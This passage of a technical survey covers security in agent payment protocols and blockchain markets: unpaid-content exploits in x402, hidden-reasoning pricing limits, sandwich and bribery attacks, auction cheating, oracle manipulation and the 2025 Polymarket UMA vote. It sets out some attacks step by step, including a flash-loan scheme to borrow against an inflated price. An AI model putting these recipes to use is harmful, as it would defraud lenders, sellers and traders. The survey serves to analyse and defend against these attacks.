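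Waiting for 12 further blocks removed the problem in the simulation but took about 25 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest waiting at least three blocks for items under $1 and 12 for items over $10. If one unit of price is a dollar, the full dataset, priced at 100, would justify the longer wait.

Ordinary web software can also give away paid content. Many websites use caches, which store pages and reuse them. In one test, a cache served a paid response to all 1,000 unpaid clients. When the server marked the response as private and not to be stored, none of them received it. Ling and colleagues found that one of nine official server add-ons skipped settlement whenever the server delivered an item by redirecting the buyer to another address.

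A facilitator's mistakes affect many sellers at once. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the tests revealed 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The most common risks were buyers getting items without paying and attacks that run up the blockchain fees facilitators pay for their users. The operators acknowledged the findings and adopted mitigations.

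### Work whose cost is unknown in advance

An AI service often can't calculate the cost of an answer until the model has finished writing it. For such cases, x402 lets the buyer authorise a maximum payment, and the seller later charges the actual cost against it. The server checks that a small minimum remains in the allowance, but doesn't reserve any of the money.

Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests against an allowance of one cent. The service answered all 50, which should have cost 4.7 cents, but only four payments succeeded, totalling about a tenth of a cent. Almost 98% of the value went unpaid. A buyer can also get an unpaid answer with a single request that costs more than the allowance. The payment fails and leaves the allowance intact, so the buyer can do it again until the authorisation expires.

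To prevent this, the facilitator can move the maximum payment into escrow before the work starts, then pay the seller the actual cost and refund the rest. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes such an escrow, which uses a cryptographic proof that the billed usage matches the service's response to settle the payment. The extra blockchain transaction would be expensive for a one-cent request, but a buyer and seller can spread its cost over a long session.

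The seller may also be unable to collect money that the buyer has. In the default configuration that Ling and colleagues tested, the facilitator verified far more payments than the ten per second it would settle. After a burst of 50 requests in a second, the service delivered every answer but collected only five payments, losing 87% of the value. A service should reserve settlement capacity before starting the work and refuse any requests beyond that capacity. A buyer could also avoid paying by disconnecting before an answer finished, because the server requested payment only afterwards.

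### Why visible output is a poor basis for a price

Many AI models produce hidden reasoning before their visible answer. The seller pays to generate both, but the buyer sees only the answer. If the price depends only on visible output, a buyer can choose questions that require a lot of hidden reasoning but only a short answer.

Suppose an answer costs the seller 1 without hidden reasoning and 9 with the maximum amount. A price of 1 is fair to an honest buyer with an easy question, but an attacker who triggers the maximum reasoning pays only a ninth of the seller's cost. A price of 9 protects the seller but charges the honest buyer nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3, which is three times the cost of the honest buyer's answer and a third of the cost of the attacker's.

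Ling and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Write P for the price, and C_min and C_max for the lowest and highest cost of producing the same visible answer. Then

(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min ≥ 1 + Θ,

where Θ is the largest possible number of hidden tokens per visible token. The price cancels out, so lowering one ratio raises the other, and at least one of them must be √(1 + Θ) or more. In the example, Θ is 8 and the gap is √9 = 3. A seller can escape the limit by charging for hidden tokens directly, but the buyer then has to trust the seller's count.

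Ling and colleagues estimate that an attacker could raise the cost of a request by a factor of 35 to 3,213, depending on the model. These figures include both hidden reasoning and much longer visible answers, so they apply to sellers who charge a fixed price per request. A seller who charges by visible length already bills for the longer answer. For OpenAI's o3, the model with the highest estimate, Θ is about 14.3, which makes the unavoidable gap about 3.9. The values of Θ come from published research, because nobody outside the AI companies can observe the hidden tokens directly.

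### A combined defence for sellers

The same paper combines three measures. The seller rejects reused nonces and caps the tokens in each session, adds a charge for the hidden reasoning it expects, and collects payment every 1,000 tokens, stopping if a payment fails. Collecting payment this often limits the loss from a disconnected buyer to about a tenth of a cent.

Ling and colleagues predict from a game-theoretic model that these measures reduce an attacker's leverage from 8.7 to 0.9. Leverage is roughly the damage per unit the attacker spends, so a value below 1 makes the attack unprofitable, though it may not deter a spiteful competitor. The defence's measured overhead was 28 milliseconds on a typical one-second request, or 2.8%.

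No attack succeeded in a test with 500 requests, from which Ling and colleagues infer an attack success rate of at most 0.6%. But only 300 of these requests were hostile; 100 were normal queries and 100 were queries that required a lot of reasoning. Counting only the hostile requests raises the upper limit to 1%. The defence also doesn't prevent a buyer from substituting one item for another. Preventing this requires the change to the signature.

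### Checking AP2 mandates when an agent uses them

An agent that retries a failed purchase or runs several tasks at once can misuse a mandate even without an attacker. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), which predates version 0.2 of AP2, proposed a checkpoint that every AP2 payment request passes through on its way to the merchant. The checkpoint computes a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares it with a hash in the signed mandate. It then reserves the mandate's nonce in one atomic step.

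| Checks | Second use for the same purchase | First use for a different purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Adding a single-use nonce | Blocked | Accepted |
| Adding a context hash | Accepted | Blocked |
| Adding both | Blocked | Blocked |

A nonce alone can't stop a thief from redirecting an unused mandate, and a context hash alone can't stop a second identical purchase, because the context is correct both times. In simulations, the two checks together blocked every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests per second. The simulated attacks were exactly those that the checks rule out by design, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The speed is more informative, although it was also measured in simulation.

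Lan and colleagues keep each nonce for 60 seconds and suggest allowing for clock differences of about five seconds. A reviewer should check that the record of each nonce also lasts for the extra time. Otherwise, someone could use a mandate immediately, then use it again just after the record expires, while the checkpoint still accepts it. The checks can't help if a merchant has manipulated the agent into signing the wrong mandate.

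### Making payment and delivery a single event

Even a payment for the right item, used only once, doesn't guarantee that the seller delivers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, propose a system in which the seller can't collect the money without releasing the result. The buyer first locks money in a payment channel, a joint account on a blockchain whose balance the two sides can update with signed messages. A program in trusted hardware manages the channel for the buyer. Each purchase then works as follows:

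1. The seller's trusted hardware produces the result and encrypts it with a new secret number.
2. The seller sends the encrypted result with an incomplete signature, which becomes valid only when combined with the secret.
3. The buyer's program checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment.
4. The seller reveals the secret, and the buyer's program decrypts the result and updates the balance.

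If the buyer's program stops responding after approving the payment, the seller can complete the signature and collect the money through the blockchain. Anyone who holds both the incomplete and the completed signature can calculate the secret from them, so the buyer can still decrypt the result.

Without the trusted hardware, a seller could encrypt garbage. The hardware guarantees that the agreed program produced the result, but not that the program's data was accurate. The design also assumes that nobody can extract keys from the hardware, although the physical attacks described earlier do this. A402 answered requests in about 350 milliseconds and handled up to 2,875 per second, because most purchases don't need their own blockchain transaction.

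| Arrangement | Main risk to the seller | Main risk to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver, then settle | The payment fails | Someone else uses the authorisation first |
| Settle, then deliver | Little | The seller keeps the money and sends nothing |
| Lock the maximum, deliver, then settle | Little | The seller overstates the cost or the delivery |
| A402 | The trusted hardware fails | The trusted hardware fails |

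The escrow described at the start achieves much the same result without trusted hardware when the buyer wants a finished dataset with a published fingerprint. A402 suits small, frequent purchases of results that don't exist until the buyer asks for them. Neither design suits an order that the seller will fulfil next week. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) addresses that case with refundable payments, which require a way to decide whether the buyer is owed a refund.

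## Keeping intermediaries from exploiting or blocking commitments

Even when payment and delivery form a single event, an intermediary such as a marketplace, relay or block producer has to carry the signed messages to the blockchain and put them in order. It can usually read messages before they take effect, trade ahead of them, reorder them or leave them out. Blockchain researchers call the profit from doing so maximal extractable value (MEV). The Stackelberg attacks on transaction ordering described earlier are one way to increase it.

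### Trading ahead of a buyer

Suppose the seller wants a currency that the buyer's agent doesn't hold. The agent swaps 100 units of its own currency at an automated exchange, a smart contract that holds 10,000 units of each currency and keeps the product of its two balances constant. If nobody interferes, the agent receives 99.01 units. Because the price may move before the swap goes through, the agent agrees to accept up to 1% less.

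Anyone who reads this order before it executes can carry out a sandwich attack. The attacker first spends about 51 units on the same currency, which raises its price. The agent then receives only 98.02 units, the least it will accept, and the attacker sells the currency for a profit of about 1 unit. These figures ignore exchange fees and follow from formulas in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (Lin, Li and Lai, 2026).

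An attacker that knows an order's direction and tolerance can guarantee a profit if it also knows that the order exceeds a minimum size, which is roughly the cost of the attack divided by the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, for example, an attack that costs 0.5 is sure to profit if the order exceeds about 50. Learning only that the order is below 200 guarantees nothing. An agent that has to reveal something about its order's size should therefore reveal an upper limit rather than a lower one, although an attacker that expects large orders may still attack without a guaranteed profit.

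### Auctions in which the auctioneer can cheat

The earlier example of a dishonest auctioneer used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true value, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose a marketplace sells an exclusive licence to the dataset this way, and two agents value it at 100 and 60. If the marketplace adds a false bid of 99, the price rises from 60 to 99 and the winner's gain falls from 40 to 1. The winner can't detect this, because an honest auction with a rival who bid 99 would look the same to it.

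An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in ways that no bidder could detect. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, summarise a trilemma that the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li proved. No auction that maximises the seller's revenue can be credible, reward truthful bids and finish in one round. With similar bidders, the choices are:

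| Auction, with a minimum price | One round | Rewards truthful bids | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays its own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, false bids can't raise what the winner pays. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent rivals to push up the price, but risks losing the sale because it doesn't know when the real bidder will drop out.

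The result for first-price auctions assumes that bidders refuse to pay more than they bid. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) questions this, because an agent that bid 80 for something worth 100 would still accept if the auctioneer then asked for 90. The agent's owner can prevent this by signing a mandate for 80 and refusing to sign another.

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the trilemma by adding a second round and assuming that the auctioneer can't break the cryptography. Bidders first submit hash commitments, which the auctioneer forwards to everyone, and then reveal their bids. The auctioneer must therefore commit to any false bids before it sees the real ones, but it can still submit several and reveal only the useful ones.

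Suppose the only real bidder values the licence at 50 or 100, with equal probability, and the minimum price is 50. An honest auctioneer earns 50. A dishonest one plants a false bid of 100, reveals it if the real bid is 100 and withholds it if the real bid is 50, earning 75 on average. A fine of 50 for each withheld bid, paid to the winner, removes this advantage. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough whenever the probability of a valuation falls quickly as valuations rise. If very high valuations remain fairly likely, there may be no large enough fine, because the auctioneer's gain from a rare, very high bidder can outweigh it.

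### Commit-and-reveal, step by step

The same two rounds work in any situation where agents must choose without seeing each other's choices:

1. Each agent picks its bid and a salt, which is a long random string.
2. It publishes a hash of the bid, the salt, its own identity and the auction's identifier, and pays a deposit.
3. At the deadline, the contract stops accepting hashes.
4. Each agent reveals its bid and salt before a second deadline.
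5. The contract recomputes the hashes, rejects any that don't match, picks the winner and slashes anyone who revealed nothing.

The salt stops rivals from guessing the amount from the hash, but it doesn't hide that somebody has bid. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that knows it is the only bidder can offer almost nothing, and that the time of a bid or the bidder's identity can also hint at the amount. In the paper's design, each agent proves anonymously that it owns one of many deposits. Producing this proof takes at most 159 milliseconds.

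If the hash doesn't include the sender's identity, a rival can publish a copy of it, wait for the original bidder to reveal, and then reveal the same bid and salt. The rival ties with a bid it didn't know when it committed. Ferreira and Weinberg describe a worse commitment scheme, which lets a rival turn a hidden bid into another hidden bid that is higher by 2. The contract can stop copying by including the sender's identity in the hash it recomputes. Including the auction's identifier also prevents anyone from reusing a hash from another auction.

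An agent that reveals last can also decide whether to reveal at all. Suppose that in a first-price auction it has committed to a bid of 100 under one identity and 61 under another. It reveals the 100 and wins if the best rival bid is 90, but if the best rival bid is 60, it reveals only the 61 and saves 39. Forfeiting the usual deposit of 30 still leaves it 9 ahead, so the deposit must exceed 39 to deter this.

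The deposit has to cover the largest possible saving, not just the average, because the agent decides whether to forfeit it after learning how much it would save. If the agent could save 39 in one auction out of ten, the average saving would be 3.9, but forfeiting a deposit of 5 would still leave it 34 ahead each time. With hidden bids of 100 and 1, it could save as much as 99. A safe deposit is therefore about as large as the highest bid the auction allows, which ties up a lot of money.

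Slashing can also penalise an honest agent if a block producer keeps out its reveal, because the contract can't distinguish a blocked reveal from a refusal. If the fine goes to the winner, a rival who blocks the reveal may collect both the licence and the deposit.

### Bribing block producers until the deadline

An escrow with a deadline has the same weakness. Suppose the seller sends the buyer an encrypted dataset. The escrow pays the seller 100 if the seller reveals the decryption key by the deadline and otherwise refunds the buyer. This is a hashed time-locked contract (HTLC). The buyer can read the key as soon as the seller's message enters the public queue. If the buyer can keep that message out of every block until the deadline, it gets both the data and its money back.

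The buyer can pay each block producer to ignore the message. Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, gives a formula for the buyer's profit, from which the bribe pays if

v > (k + 1) × b + fees,

where v is the money in escrow, k the number of blocks before the deadline, and b the bribe per block, which must exceed the fee on the seller's message. If that fee is 0.10 and the bribe 0.11, the attack pays whenever the deadline is less than about 900 blocks away. On Ethereum, which has a block every 12 seconds, that is three hours.

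Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-HTLC*, found a cheaper method, in which the buyer offers one large fee on its own refund. Only the producer of the block in which the refund becomes valid can collect this fee. Write a for the fee on the seller's message, f for the fee on an ordinary transaction and B for the fee on the refund. A producer who leaves out the seller's message gives up a − f now. In return, it keeps a chance λ, equal to its share of all blocks, of earning B − f later. It therefore waits if λ(B − f) > a − f, which means

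B > f + (a − f)/λ.

Suppose the ordinary fee f is 0.09, the seller offers a fee of 0.10, and the smallest block producer makes a share λ = 1% of blocks. The buyer can then recover an escrow of v = 100 with a bribe just above 1.09. A longer deadline doesn't raise the bribe needed if every producer plans ahead. The seller can block this attack by offering a fee above f + λ(v − f), also about 1.09 here, because the buyer can't offer more than the escrow holds. Tsabary and colleagues identified a real payment contract in which a bribe of $2 could have captured more than $25,000.

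Longer deadlines help if some producers take the best fee available now. If such producers make 10% of blocks, the seller's message has an 88% chance of getting through within 20 blocks. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) estimates that Bitcoin contracts with a deadline of 144 blocks, about a day, resist bribes below roughly 36 times the fee. In the example, that limit is only 3.6, and a buyer would pay more than that to recover 100.

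Several designs try to make the bribe unprofitable by requiring the buyer to post collateral and to reveal a second secret when it claims a refund.

| Design | If the buyer claims a refund after the seller has revealed the key | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HTLC | The buyer gets the money | Cheap bribes |
| MAD-HTLC | Anyone who knows both secrets can take the price and the collateral | The buyer and a producer can agree to share the money |
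| He-HTLC | A producer can take only the collateral, and the contract destroys the price | Producers can bribe each other to delay the key and then take the collateral |
| DEMBA | The seller, who also posts collateral, can have the price destroyed | The seller can punish the buyer but still goes unpaid |

*4-Swap* (2025) explains that MAD-HTLC works because the refund request contains the second secret, so a producer who sees it can take everything instead of accepting the bribe. With collateral of 30, a selfish buyer would rather leave the seller alone and get the 30 back, but a spiteful buyer can give up the 30 to make the seller lose 100.

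Awathare, who designed DEMBA, also shows how a buyer can attack MAD-HTLC and keep nearly as much as it would from attacking a plain HTLC. On Ethereum, the seller's claim costs 38% less with DEMBA than with MAD-HTLC and 7% more than with He-HTLC. For a small sale, the simplest remedy is still for the seller to reveal the key early and offer a fee above about 1% of the price.

### What it costs to block a message

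The same arithmetic applies to complaints. A seller who has sent a worthless file gains 130 if the buyer's complaint misses the deadline, because the seller collects the price and keeps the deposit. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) calculates the cost of keeping a typical transaction out of Ethereum's blocks at late 2025 fees. The last column applies those figures to a contract with 100 euros at stake.

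| Arrangement | Cost of blocking for 10 blocks (2 minutes) | Deadline at which blocking costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One producer decides (Ethereum in early 2026) | About €1 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| FOCIL: 16 validators list transactions that the block must include | At most €15.40 | At least 13 minutes |
| 16 producers each make part of the block | At most €16 | About 13 minutes or more |
| AUCIL: 32 list-makers compete in an auction | At most €33 | At least 6 minutes |
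| FairFIL: the next block must include whatever this one left out | About €141 | About a minute and a half |

Spiesberger and Hartenstein propose FairFIL, which requires a producer to publish a list of everything it excluded. The next producer loses its whole block reward if it ignores that list. Blocking a message for a single block still costs only about €0.10, so even FairFIL can't protect a deadline one block away.

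FOCIL is closer to use. *Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Stouka, Ma and Thiery, 2025) describes it as the main protection against censorship in Ethereum's planned Hegotá upgrade, which Spiesberger and Hartenstein say is scheduled for late 2026. The low cost of attacking it in the table assumes that every list-maker takes bribes, but one honest list-maker is enough to force a message into the block. If each list-maker independently had a 5% chance of refusing on principle, an attacker could keep a message out of a single block 44% of the time, but out of ten consecutive blocks only about once in 3,700 attempts.

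*Price of Censorship* (Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of a bribe to block a message with what the user pays to send it. At Ethereum's early 2026 fees, blocking costs about 9% of the user's payment when there is one producer and about 2.5 times the payment when there are 49. Adding producers therefore helps a lot, but message fees are tiny next to the money in many escrows. A designer should compare the total cost of blocking until the deadline with the amount at stake.

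The reveal deadline in an auction needs the same check. If suppressing a reveal costs €0.10 per block, a rival can spend about €5 to suppress one for ten minutes and might collect a €40 deposit.

An agent can also send its message through several relays. Saraf and colleagues cite monitoring sites that reported half of all relays censoring some transactions in early 2026. If each relay had an independent 50% chance of dropping a message, using five would reduce the chance of losing it to about 3%. But each relay can also read the message. If each had a 5% chance of leaking it, using five would raise the chance of a leak to about 23%. The relays may not be independent, since two companies assembled more than 80% of Ethereum's blocks in 2024 and 2025. An agent should send a complaint that contains no secrets to as many relays as possible, but it should encrypt a trade that others could exploit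 before sending it.

### Private queues still leak

Many users try to avoid front-running by sending transactions privately to a block producer. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on these transactions across six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026.

| Blockchain | Attacks | Attackers' net profit | How attackers got ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
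| Solana | 28.0 million | $345.2 million | Block producers at first, then applications such as trading bots |
| Tron | 38,567 | $642,542 | Faster connections in a first-come, first-served queue |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | $254,566 | Auctions that show traders part of a private order |
| Base | 1,889 | $2,416 | A software leak and predictable victims |
| Arbitrum and Monad | None found | – | – |

Another 2,576 attacks on Ethereum happened after the network discarded a block and exposed the private transactions inside it. On Base, some victims traded so predictably that attackers didn't need to see their orders. An agent that makes the same purchase every hour is vulnerable for the same reason, even if its orders are perfectly encrypted.

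*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives more reassuring results for rollups, secondary blockchains such as Base and Arbitrum that settle on Ethereum. Most apparent sandwiches there were false positives, and the median attack lost money. Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots with at least 100 sandwiches, most of them profitable, and found few such bots on Base and none on Arbitrum. Both results suggest that outsiders struggle to attack these queues. However, the single operator who orders transactions on each rollup can still read them all, so users depend on that operator not to exploit them.

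### Encrypted queues

An encrypted queue hides transactions from the block producer too. Agents broadcast encrypted transactions, and the producer fixes their order before a committee decrypts them and the blockchain executes them. Trusted hardware can hold the key instead, but it has the weaknesses described earlier. If users held their own keys, they could refuse to decrypt whenever the order turned out badly for them, as in commit-and-reveal.

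The main weakness of an encrypted mempool is the committee that decrypts its transactions. If two thirds of the members must cooperate to decrypt, the same two thirds can secretly decrypt early and sell what they learn. *On the limits of encrypted mempools* (Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach) notes that this leaves no public evidence, so there is no basis for slashing. A wallet company that encrypts transactions for its users can also read them. The size, time, sender and fee of an encrypted transaction may also reveal its purpose, and many users might sell their keys for a small rebate.

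The damage depends on how long a stolen key works. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) considers a queue in which early access is worth up to $50,000 per period. If each period counts for 5% less than the one before, a permanent key is worth up to $1 million, twenty times as much as a key that works for one period. Issuing a new key each period therefore greatly reduces the temptation to steal one, whether or not anyone can detect the theft.

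Encryption also leaves open attacks that don't depend on reading an order in advance. Lin and colleagues show that after the buyer's swap of 100, another trader can still earn up to 0.99 by moving the exchange's price back to the market level, though this doesn't worsen the buyer's own price. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) points to a more harmful effect. Traders who see a distorted price after decryption can't correct it until the next batch, and meanwhile an attacker can profit from contracts that rely on that price.

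*SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) adds that current encrypted mempools prevent the auctions that return some trading profits to users. Encryption is therefore easiest to justify for large orders, where front-running would cost more than the lost rebate.

### Batch auctions

A batch auction collects orders for a fixed period and then fills them all at one price, so an intermediary gains nothing by rearranging orders within a batch. It can still profit by adding or removing orders.

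Suppose the marketplace sells two licences in a batch and receives bids of 100, 90 and 60. Both winners pay the highest losing bid, 60. If the operator works for the seller, it can add a false bid of 89 and collect 58 more in total. If it works for the winners, it can leave out the bid of 60, and the price falls to the minimum.

A batch therefore also needs sealed bids and a guarantee that every bid on time will count. Alpos and colleagues combine both in a single-item auction. A committee time-stamps each hidden bid without reading it, and a version of FOCIL then forces the revealed bids into the auction. This removes the single operator, but bidders must trust that most of the committee and at least one list-maker are honest. They also need a network that hides who sent each bid, and they must bid slightly early because messages take time to arrive and the committee's clocks may differ.

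## Securing price feeds and voting oracles

A contract can receive every message on time and in a fair order and still pay the wrong party, because it relies on an oracle for facts from outside the blockchain. If the oracle reports that the seller has delivered, the escrow pays the 100 whether or not the buyer received anything. An audit of the escrow would find no mistake, since the code handles the report correctly. A reviewer therefore has to estimate what it would cost to make the oracle report something false, and compare that with what an attacker would gain. If the oracle reports a price, the attacker can move that price by trading on the market the oracle reads. If it reports a judgement, such as whether the rows in a dataset are accurate, the attacker can buy votes or bribe the people who decide.

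### Borrowing against a false price

Many contracts read prices from automated exchanges like the one in the earlier currency swap, which keep the product of their two balances constant. Suppose such a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000,000 dollars, so that a token costs 1,000 dollars. A lending contract reads this price and lends up to 75% of the value of any tokens that a borrower puts up as collateral. Ignoring fees, an attacker can proceed as follows:

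1. They buy tokens from the pool for 1,000,000 dollars. The pool now holds 2,000,000 dollars and 500 tokens, so its price is 4,000.
2. They put up 100 of their 500 new tokens as collateral. The lender values these at 400,000 dollars and lends 300,000.
3. They sell the other 400 tokens back to the pool for about 889,000 dollars.
4. They never repay the loan, and the lender keeps tokens worth 100,000.

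The attacker spends 1,000,000 and ends with 1,189,000. They can borrow the initial 1,000,000 through a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. The lender therefore risks nothing and asks for no collateral, and an attacker whose plan fails loses only the transaction fee.

A payment contract can have the same weakness. Suppose the buyer owes 100 dollars for the dataset and pays in this token, and the escrow converts the amount at the pool's price. A buyer who raises the price to 4,000 pays with tokens worth only 25 dollars, saving 75 dollars. With an exchange fee of 0.3%, pushing the price up and back would cost about 6,000 dollars, so the attack would be profitable only against more than 80 such contracts at once.

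An attacker can also distort some prices without trading. If a contract values a share in a fund by dividing the fund's balance by the number of shares, a donation to the fund raises the value of every share. In one theft that a16z crypto studied, the pricing formula dampened the effect of large trades, but the thief raised the price anyway by destroying tokens and donating to the pool. An AI agent trying to reproduce this attack saw in some runs that trades didn't move the price, and wrongly concluded that the price was safe. A reviewer should check whether an outsider can change any number in the formula.

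### Averages, medians and delay

The lender can use a time-weighted average price instead of the current one. Suppose it averages over 150 blocks, which is half an hour on Ethereum. If the price is 4,000 in one block and 1,000 in the other 149, the average is 1,020. The lender offers 76,500 against the 100 tokens, which are worth 100,000, so an attacker who abandons them loses money. If the average uses only the price at the end of each block, a flash loan has no effect, because the attacker has to sell the tokens back before the transaction ends.

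To profit from the loan, the attacker would have to lift the average above 1,333. At a price of 4,000, this takes 17 blocks and the attacker's own money, and during that time anyone can sell tokens to the pool at the inflated price. Each time other traders bring the price back to 1,000, the attacker is left with 500 tokens that cost a million dollars and are worth half that. A price above 51,000 in a single block would also lift the average far enough, but a median over the 150 blocks would ignore it.

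Medians also help when the lender combines several sources. If five exchanges report 998, 999, 1,000, 1,002 and 4,000, the average is about 1,600 but the median is 1,000. An attacker would have to corrupt three of the five to move the median far. If three of them copy their price from the same pool, though, the attacker only has to manipulate that pool. According to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*, Chainlink, the largest network of oracles, collects prices from multiple independent providers and publishes a combined figure.

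Accurate price reporting does not protect against someone who moves the real market. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on traders who manipulated bets settled by Chainlink by moving the underlying price just before settlement. Polymarket, a platform for betting on events, now settles bets on price movements by comparing time-averaged Chainlink prices from the start and end of the period, so a brief jump has less effect.

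Averages react slowly to real changes, however. If the token's true price suddenly halves to 500, 100 tokens worth 50,000 would at first still support a loan of 75,000. Borrowers could get more than their tokens are worth until the half-hour average fell to 667, which takes 20 minutes. For new loans, the lender can use the lower of the current price and the average. It shouldn't use the same rule to decide when to sell existing borrowers' collateral, because an attacker could then force a sale by briefly pushing the current price down.

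### Optimistic oracles and token votes

People have to judge questions such as whether a seller delivered accurate data, because no exchange publishes the answer. Asking them about every contract would be slow and expensive. An optimistic oracle avoids most of this work by accepting a claim unless someone challenges it within a set time.

UMA, an optimistic oracle on Ethereum, decides most of Polymarket's non-price bets. Traders buy "Yes" or "No" tokens on a question, and each winning token later pays one dollar. Under Polymarket's rules, the answer is settled as follows:

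1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a deposit, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. A first challenge leads to a new proposal. A challenge to that proposal leads to a vote.
4. After a debate of 24 to 48 hours, holders of UMA's own token vote for about 48 hours, with one vote per token.

According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the winner of a dispute gets back their deposit and half of the loser's. A challenger therefore gains $375 if they win and loses their $750 deposit if they don't. Unless they have also bet on the question, challengers need to be more than two-thirds sure of winning the vote to expect a profit. If they expect a corrupt vote, they have no reason to challenge a false answer, so it can be accepted without a vote.

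Disputes are rare, and most are routine. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. In 54% of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined, voters decided it was too early to answer. But an attacker only needs to corrupt the few votes in which a lot of money depends on the result.

### The Polymarket vote of March 2025

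In one such market, traders bet on the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" The proposed deal was to give the United States access to Ukrainian minerals, and the market had a trading volume of about $7 million. The rules required official confirmation from both governments, according to Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet*. Neither had confirmed a deal. Traders Union's *Polymarket traders seek refund after UMA whale swayed $500 billion Ukraine-U.S. mineral* reports that Trump was still saying on 25 March that he expected one.

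Someone nevertheless proposed "Yes". Other users challenged the answer, and the dispute went to a vote. One holder cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly 25% of the vote, and "Yes" won. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reports that the market's implied chance of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Anyone who had bought "Yes" tokens at 9 cents received a dollar for each.

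Polymarket called the incident unprecedented and acknowledged that the market had resolved too early. It still defended UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules (CoinDesk, 2025). It refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

Liu and colleagues put the share of votes needed to decide an outcome at 65%. If that threshold applied in March 2025, the large holder's 25% was not enough alone, and other voters must have supplied at least another 40%. UMA penalises people who vote with the minority, so a voter who expects a large holder to choose "Yes" has a reason to do the same, even without believing it. Some of the other voters may have reasoned this way, or may have read the rules differently. Wu Blockchain, a cryptocurrency news account, claims that the large holder profited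 from the result. Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, says that it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

UMA and Polymarket have since changed several parts of the process:

- In August 2025, UMA voted to let only approved addresses propose answers for Polymarket. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses, including employees of both organisations and users with more than 20 proposals and an accuracy above 95%. Anyone can still challenge.
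- In July 2026, OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter audit* (2026) reviewed a new contract that connects UMA to Polymarket. It records a final answer only when a trusted operator settles the request. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also decide a market directly.
- In October 2026, Polymarket began testing a system that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), it planned to use the system for new markets from 2 November.

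The list of approved proposers makes a premature "Yes" less likely, but UMA's token holders still decide disputes that reach a vote, so a large holder can still sway a vote. The trusted operators let Polymarket intervene if a vote goes wrong, but they could also corrupt the result themselves. OpenZeppelin's audit assumed that all of them were honest.

### Who holds the votes

Voting power in UMA remains concentrated. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* carries a 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis, which found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters were directly linked to a Polymarket account. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

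A financial interest doesn't prove that these people voted dishonestly. One voter who regularly bet on disputed questions argued that having money at stake gave him a reason to research them properly. Wallet counts are also an imperfect measure of concentration. One person can use several wallets, as in March 2025, so the true concentration may be higher. A single group can also vote on behalf of many holders, as the UMA.rocks committee does. It cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

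### How much stake a vote needs

To deter corruption, voters can commit a deposit to each vote, usually called their stake, and lose it if they support a false answer. Suppose an attacker needs a share α of the committed stake to control the result and would gain G from a false answer. The stake that the attacker risks must be at least as large as the gain, so

committed stake ≥ G/α.

If an attacker needs half the stake to control the vote and would gain 2 million by doing so, voters must commit at least 4 million in total to make the attack unprofitable. If control takes 65% of the stake, about 3.1 million would be enough, because the attacker would have to hold a larger share.

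The rule works only if corrupt voters lose their stake. In UMA, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so a successful attacker is never in the minority and forfeits nothing. The main deterrent is that an obvious fraud might reduce the value of UMA's token. If attackers gain 2 million from the fraud and hold tokens worth another 2 million, a 10% fall in the token's price loses them only 200,000.

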